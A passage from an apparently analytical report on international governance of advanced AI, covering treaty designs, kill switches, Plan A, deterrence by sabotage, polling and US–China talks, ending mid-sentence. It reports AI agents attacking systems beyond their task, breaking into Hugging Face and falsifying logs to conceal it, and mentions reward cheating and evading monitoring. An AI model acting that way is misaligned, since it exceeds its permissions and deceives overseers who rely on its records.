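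Better technology might help. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme combines special-purpose hardware in each data centre with a jointly verified facility that checks the results without revealing private data. If it worked, it would come close to the ideal inspector in Coe and Vaynman's model, who reports only whether a state has complied.

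But the treaty also depends on the distinction between training AI and running it, and that distinction has become less useful. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, Rendall and colleagues called AI coding agents crucial to AI engineering. If a trained AI can help design its successor, inspectors also need to know what it is being used for, which exposes much more information. The 1946 plans had a similar weakness because they relied on "denatured" fuel.

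### A project owned by several countries

Forethought, a research group, modelled its proposed AGI project on Intelsat, an international satellite consortium. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's permission to train any system outside it with more than $10^{27}$ operations. The plan is at level 4 because the members would own the dangerous activity together.

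The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The allies and other shareholders could block the United States on these decisions but could never outvote it, so the project would have no supranational authority over its most powerful member.

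The allies' protection is also weaker than it looks. In the proposal's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text leaves this out. Companies may buy shares without voting rights, which would raise the American share of the votes that remain. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, the United States would have

$$\frac{52}{100-22} = \frac{2}{3}$$

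of the votes and could make major decisions alone. If the 10% set aside for countries in good standing carried no votes either, company purchases of 12 points would be enough.

The founders' other safeguard is a set of kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Forethought acknowledges that Washington plausibly would not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

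China could join later, but only as a minority shareholder in an organisation that its main rival controlled. The project would look much like an alliance to China, just as a League of Nations air force would have looked to Germany in the late 1930s.

The author tentatively considers the project feasible, but says that many of the threats allies might make to win a share are very unlikely today. The author has also become less sure that the project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The author published the note mainly to have a design ready in case political opinion suddenly changed. This fits Kingdon's finding that proposals usually have to exist before a policy window opens.

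(William MacAskill of Forethought has separately proposed a global convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Rendall and colleagues list it among calls for international restrictions or a moratorium.)

### Plan A

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, describes how the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could audit. The planners estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. Companies would continue to train AI below a capability ceiling. The two governments would raise this ceiling together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about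 the level of the most brilliant humans.

Plan A has no central world regulator. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, frontier training centres would publish their methods, while centres serving customers would stay private. Each country's regulator could then see what the others allowed. Secret projects would also benefit, because they could copy the published methods.

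The most original part of the plan is its answer to the staging problem, "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that neither country could defend its sites, so each would destroy them if the deal collapsed. Both would then fall back on smaller stores of chips, sized to reflect the balance before the deal, so neither could easily walk away with what it had gained.

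The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that governments would accept this. It points out that the plan includes no procedure for deciding what companies may do with their chips. In the scenario, a practice is banned if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" judges it unsafe. One of the plan's authors replied that they had chosen a loose structure after debating it, would welcome a better one, and thought transparency and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present. That may be true, but Washington and Beijing would want to know how they would settle an ordinary disagreement before each gave the other the power to cripple its economy.

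The essay also argues that the threat would work less well than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, while experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Suppose a serious violation has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Monitors catch 90% of real violations, but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

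$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 27\%$$

If a government destroyed its rival's data centres at every alarm, it would be wrong almost three times out of four, but if it waited for proof, it might act too late.

If the threat failed, the deal could leave the world worse off than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that years of permitted construction would leave far more chips available for a race. The harm depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. The extra chips hardly matter to someone who already expects extinction, but someone who puts the risk at 10% could expect them to raise it substantially.

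The planners give the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 7% a year. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a co-author's estimate that the chance of a great future is 95% if the countries carry out the plan well, and 20% with no slowdown. The higher figure assumes that the deal survives. If a breakdown returned the world to the 20% case, the overall chance would be about 58%, still a large improvement but much less reassuring.

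The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and calls it "plausible enough to aim for". In its story, the United States has unusually wise leaders, while other countries are meant to act in their own interests. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from a tie. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that attract China would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Audits and kill switches do not solve this problem of relative gains.

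### The campaign for a new Baruch Plan

Rufo Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants President Trump to co-lead a US–China treaty inspired by the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. His coalition of ten organisations aims to persuade about a dozen people who might influence Trump. A treaty that closely followed the 1946 proposal would be at level 4, with an international body controlling the dangerous activities and no country able to veto punishment for violations.

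The campaign considers its proposal politically feasible because one president's support could be decisive. That support might be enough to get an official American proposal, but the Soviet Union rejected the original Baruch Plan even though a president backed it.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of the comparison rightly point out that in 1946 the US government owned the atomic plants and no company was selling atomic power. Private companies now develop the most advanced AI and sell it widely, so an agreement would impose immediate costs on powerful businesses and their customers. Plan A expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

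AI's strength is also harder to measure than that of planes or missiles, according to Rendall and colleagues, who note that estimates of what AI systems can do are often wrong. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen trained model can be copied.

Chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. This concentration is the best practical argument for control, but it may not last. Groves's effort to buy up the world's uranium did not prevent a Soviet bomb, and China is already building its own chip industry.

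A third difference is that nuclear weapons have diminishing returns. Once a country can survive an attack and destroy the attacker in return, more warheads add little, so it can safely accept a limit. Nobody knows of a similar point for AI, beyond which more capability adds little. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find submarines or stop missiles, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do so. If Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence limits how much military advantage a lead in AI can bring, which makes a deal easier to reach.

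Finally, no event has demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima did that of nuclear weapons, so policymakers may continue to dismiss it, as Rendall and colleagues expect. A disaster might change their minds, but the hydrogen bomb created no opportunity for international control in the 1950s.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. The United States would have welcomed the failure of the Soviet bomb programme, but a Chinese AI that escaped human control could threaten Americans as much as anyone. Each country therefore has a reason to help the other avoid accidents. The United States set a precedent when it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

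How much this common interest achieves depends on how likely leaders think an accident is. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 5, winning the race with a controllable superintelligence at 10, and losing control at −100. If $q$ is the chance that the winner loses control, winning is better than mutual restraint only when

$$10(1-q) - 100q > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad q < 4.5\%$$

A leader who thinks the risk is 10% should prefer restraint if the rival will also accept it, while one who thinks it is 2% should prefer to win. Many people would call the danger unlikely at either estimate, yet the two estimates lead to opposite policies. This disagreement about risk is probably a bigger obstacle than any detail of institutional design.

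### Keeping a national lead

Those who favour racing to build advanced AI also worry about losing control of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the country time to work on safety at the critical moment and allow it to then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. If China would cheat on any agreement, pursuing such a lead may be the best option.

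Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would neither attack before the United States won nor resist American terms afterwards. They also doubt that the United States would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. A six-month lead allows at most six months of caution, and a government that fears losing its lead may not use even that.

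They also question whether there is a race to superintelligence. China does not obviously behave as if it is trying to get there first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. China might still start racing if American officials keep insisting that it already is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states could restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, others would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The three think this already describes the situation that the leading AI powers face. A major advantage is that no state has to sign a treaty or admit inspectors.

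The threat may be hard to carry out. Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks might fail, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. They think a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Deterrence would then be most credible when little time remained to act, and governments would have a reason to hide their best projects.

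Deterrence is also only partly an alternative to the draft treaty and Plan A, because both rely on threats of sabotage or destruction. Neither has another way to stop a great power that breaks the rules. Both add better information about when to act, and agreed limits below which no state needs to act.

### Narrower agreements

Other analysts ask for much less. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises a suggestion by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that talks should aim for some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. It argues that this would wrongly treat a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation.

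Such cooperation is at level 1, communication between states, so it avoids the problems of inspection and staging. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if more ambitious proposals failed, and that a country should share solutions to alignment even without a deal. The approach fits the historical record, since rivals have accepted communication much more readily than inspection. But it would not stop either country from building an uncontrollable system, and some safety techniques could speed up the race by making AI more useful.

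### Could the controller become a tyrant?

A body strong enough to stop superintelligence might abuse its power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They reply mainly that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They add that narrow powers and multilateral control would reduce the risk of abuse.

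The comparison with unchecked companies is fair, but the draft treaty has few protections for anyone outside the United States and China. The veto protects those two countries from each other. A council on which other countries have no vote could impose new rules they had rejected, and even authorize military attacks on them.

The danger also depends on whether an authority builds powerful AI or only forbids it. Inspectors enforcing a halt could harass researchers and spy on companies, but they would not control a superintelligence. Those running Forethought's proposed project would, so the proposal calls for several democracies to share control and lists concentrated power among the main reasons for hesitation. A purely American project would not remove the danger because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a national monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

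In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one commenter objected more generally that any plan to manage AI safely and spread power widely has a similar version in which the governments running it keep the power for themselves, and that they would have every reason to choose that version. A defender of Plan A answered that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments under public scrutiny are much less dangerous than one dictator. This is a good reason to prefer some designs to others, but it does not explain why the two most powerful governments would choose a design that gave them less power.

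## Public and elite support for international limits on AI, 2023 to 2026

Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated, and since September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies have been asking for limits too. Very little of this amounts to support for an international body that could overrule the United States. Pollsters have rarely asked about such a body, and the company leaders mostly want domestic laws or agreements among their companies.

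### American support for regulation

Some of the most detailed polling comes from groups that favour stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no obvious stake in the results, published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

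| Date | Pollster | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI, or no regulation? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory standards? | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
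| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | Agree 82%, disagree 8% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Should the United States coordinate with allies on AI standards? | Support 55%, oppose 26% |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress | The Sanders and Casar bill | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

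Support for a ban is 21% when the alternative is mandatory standards and 63% when the alternative is no regulation. The 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill is therefore better evidence that voters would tolerate a ban than that they prefer one. The 1946 and 1947 polls on world government had the same weakness.

Support for domestic AI rules looks solid because different pollsters keep finding it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 people in June and July 2026, and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

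The proposal to coordinate with allies is the only one in the table that involves other countries, and it drew less support than any of the institute's proposals for domestic safety rules. Yet such coordination is only level 1 on the scale of authority (communication between states). None of the questions is about giving anyone outside the United States power over American AI.

### Questions about international bodies

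Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, came closer to asking about international authority. In a March and April 2025 survey for RAND, an American research institute, they asked 2,000 US adults whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a "multinational partnership".

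The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the arrangements, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues take this as a sign that Americans trust international bodies. The combined figure overstates that trust, because a public-private partnership could involve only the US government and American companies. A multinational partnership also need not have the power to overrule anyone. Forethought's proposed project would count as one, even though the United States would hold 52% of the shares.

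Their statistical analysis, which is more informative, compares people who chose each arrangement with people who chose "none of the above", holding age, income and other views constant. Each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23% ($e^{0.208} \approx 1.23$). Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14%, but had no significant effect on choosing a multinational partnership. Concern about Chinese leadership thus seems to increase support for national control without reducing support for international control.

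The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed Americans on who should decide how advanced AI develops. Their top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Just under two-thirds also supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. People who trust scientists to give advice may well still object if a foreign majority could impose that advice on their country.

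American attitudes to China have softened. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that more than half of Americans support cooperation with China. Exame's *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026) puts the figure at 57% of 2,156 adults surveyed in July 2026, and reports that support among Republicans rose ten points in a year. The question was about relations in general, so the result is weak evidence of whether Americans would admit Chinese inspectors to a data centre.

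Nearly all this evidence is American, which is a serious limitation because an agreement would also need Beijing's support. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Someone who likes AI products could still want a limit on superintelligence, but there is no sign in China of the public alarm that American politicians now have to respond to.

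### What happens when the question mentions China

Early polls suggested that Americans did not accept the argument for racing China. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov asked 1,118 people about five versions of the "better us than China" argument, and a majority rejected each one, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that in the institute's June 2024 poll of 1,040 people, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over being the first country with extremely powerful AI.

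That question was loaded, though, because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made caution sound like a way of resisting China. In the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI, while 23% wanted to build one as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option would put Washington in control, which China would have no reason to accept.

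Answers are less one-sided when poll questions mention the drawbacks of slowing AI development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Taegan Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether slowing down, and perhaps falling behind, was acceptable to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

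Quinnipiac's results from the same month look more favourable to caution. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, but 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half of respondents must have said both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found a similar mixture among 2,051 adults. They wanted AI development slowed rather than stopped, and most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

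These wishes are compatible if China slows down too. A voter who refuses to fall behind might accept a limit on both countries, but most polls on slowing down omit that option. Many Americans, though, might not consider even a mutual limit fair. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36% thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was. Someone who believes China is ahead would see a freeze on both countries as preserving China's advantage. The same worry about the Soviet Union cut support for the nuclear freeze by more than half.

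Pollsters could run a better test by asking whether American companies should stop training more powerful AI if China did the same and foreign inspectors could enter data centres in both countries. They could then drop either the inspections or China's promise from the question and see which change affected support more.

### Scientists, religious leaders and Congress

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They could all sign because the statement did not call for any specific action.

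The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, went further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The statement did not specify who would impose the prohibition or how countries would verify each other's compliance.

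Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists on 30 October that many of the necessary ethical principles were already known, and that the world needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. This is a more direct appeal for international institutions than either statement made, although "institutions" could mean anything from a forum to an inspectorate.

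On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal for deterrence by sabotage with two others, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people. Wang wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", but he did not call for a treaty.

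Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, went much further when she shared the essay. According to VOA, she said Congress urgently had to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, this would be national legislation, which would bind companies in the United States but not those in China.

### What the companies asked for

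The companies' campaign had begun in September with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

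Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a pace of development, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the last step concerns rival great powers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his conditions for it were to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to make sure that a slowdown did not let China overtake the United States. His position is close to the strategy of negotiating from a national lead.

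In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for an American law requiring testing, resident evaluators and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and would raise the limits as safety techniques improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

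The two men had asked for much more in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which called for an international authority with inspectors (level 3 of the scale). The 2026 version falls outside the scale because it binds no state. It may be easier to start, since a few companies can agree faster than governments. But Amodei pointed out that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, and a developer that had not joined could carry on.

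The public would probably prefer firmer limits on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62% wanted the government to lead on safety standards and 24% wanted companies to. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### The argument over what to measure

An agreed limit also needs a measurable quantity. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki had suggested using perplexity, along with other measurements, a week earlier. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next piece of text. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

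Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he doubted that perplexity, or the closely related "pretraining loss", could serve as the limit, because companies measure it before a second stage of training that now produces much of a model's ability.

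The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives some of his evidence in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores in the last column come from an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. He added that a limit on the first stage would push them to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. SALT had a similar effect because it froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads.

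His objection matters for treaties too. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. Forethought's plan would require permission only above $10^{27}$, so it would not have covered those models.

Kaplan preferred a mix of measures, including tests of finished models, direct checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. These would be harder to cheat but would reveal more of each company's work. A regulator could probably manage that disclosure within one country, but between the United States and China it would raise the transparency-security trade-off again.

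### The charge that the appeals are tactical

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei should not set the pace because his company, Anthropic, is ahead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the first essay appeared. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that slow everyone, although Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine.

The blog TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a more specific complaint about the second essay, published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Outsiders could not check either claim. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay to investors as a business risk.

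TechTrenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The complaint about checking is stronger, and resident evaluators would address it only if they could publish their findings.

Support from competitors is some evidence that the worry extends beyond one company's interests. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI all backed the first essay, and companies that are behind have less to gain from a slowdown. But praising an essay commits a company to little. OpenAI went further when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, although InfoCom relays a report linking the suspension to a series of security incidents, so the company may have had little choice.

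Someone who proposes a rule can be both sincere and self-interested, and the rule can be useful whatever their motives. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays that their rivals did not have to match, but each company decided how long to wait, a choice it would lose under a binding limit.

### Elite opposition

Chinese critics also see the appeals as self-serving, but think they serve the United States. In a passage Alberto quotes, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. That view is reasonable from Beijing's perspective, since Amodei supports chip controls. In Washington, President Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

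Some American analysts doubt that the case for slowing down AI development is strong enough yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, assesses an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to pace development. They agree that AI is moving towards automating its own research, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress or create severe risks. They also worry that governments would regulate badly or concentrate power in a few companies. They recommend preparing, for instance by developing verification technology that would let countries that distrust each other make a deal later.

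Others want a slowdown but question whether it needs a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States might keep much of its lead. This argument may be right for a modest delay, but it also gives Washington a reason not to negotiate.

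In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi criticizes Anthropic from the opposite direction. He considers even the company's idea of good practice woefully inadequate, and thinks that by racing to set an example, it also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

### Comparison with 1946 to 1949

The people who control the technology are more prominent in the current campaign than they were in the 1940s. The atomic scientists built the bomb for a government that then owned it, whereas Altman and Amodei can slow their own companies without asking anyone. Current proposals are also narrower. Twenty-two senators backed a resolution for world federation in 1949, but the bill and appeal from Sanders, Casar and Ansari cover only what American companies may build.

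Public support for international authority looks no stronger than in 1946, though the poll questions are too different for a firm comparison. That year, 54% of Americans told Gallup that the UN should become a world government. In June 2026, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards. Nobody asked the 1946 question again, so these polls don't show that opinion has hardened against world government. But campaigners for a binding treaty now have to infer support from questions about milder measures, while those in 1946 had a poll that seemed to support the idea.

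The two campaigns also differ in organisation. The United World Federalists had dues-paying members in hundreds of local chapters. More than 100,000 people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but signing takes little effort and does not create local chapters that can keep lobbying senators after press coverage fades.

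## What governments have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

While companies and voters asked for limits on AI, the American and Chinese governments mostly agreed to talk. Since 2023 they have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, opened an official dialogue and decided to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. These steps are all at level 1 of the scale, communication between states, and neither government has accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

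### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also restored contacts between their armed forces, which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came to discuss AI safety and the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official, objected to American restrictions on China's technology and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, and each emphasized its own complaint. They did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

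The United States and China had more success on a narrower subject. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because it, Britain and France had already made the same promise, and China probably had no plan to let software launch its missiles either.

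The Lima understanding is still at level 1, even though it is worded as a limit, because no satellite can show whether an officer or a program makes the decision in a command bunker. It also doesn't say how far an officer may rely on an AI's advice.

### Mythos and the return to talks

The contacts lapsed when President Trump took office in January 2025 and treated AI mainly as a race with China. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. It was the first model to break through a small simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger.

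About five weeks later, Trump visited Beijing. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported on 19 May that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump. After the summit, Stanford's DigiChina project gathered specialists, who were cautious. Its *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

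Mythos probably helped, but the timing doesn't prove it. Trump had agreed to visit Beijing months before the model appeared, and the leaders would very likely have discussed AI anyway. The agenda is better evidence. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent wanted protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These dangers threaten both countries, whoever is ahead. The superpowers shared a similar interest when they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

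Chinese commentators instead argued, according to Asia Times, that Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The two leaders had agreed on the dialogue two months before the conference, which counts against this explanation.

### The September dialogue and the incident channel

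Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held the first round of AI talks on 20 September 2026, alongside their trade talks, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and approved the results.

A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry published nearly the same commitments, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The ministry's text used "AI" throughout, although the White House had announced that the leaders agreed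 to use Trump's term, "SI".

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the ministry also promised that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

A recent accident had made the need for an AI channel clearer. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Anthropic's chief executive had cited the attack in September. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents like these entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking China.

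In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, an American official might learn about an accident at an American company from Beijing. The leaders who used the 1963 hotline seldom had that problem, because the missiles belonged to their own armed forces.

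A channel is also only as useful as its messages are believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American AI breaks into a Chinese network and Beijing sees a 40% chance that the attack was deliberate. Washington calls to say it was an accident. An innocent government would always make this call, but a guilty one might make it 80% of the time. After the call, Beijing should put the chance of a deliberate attack at

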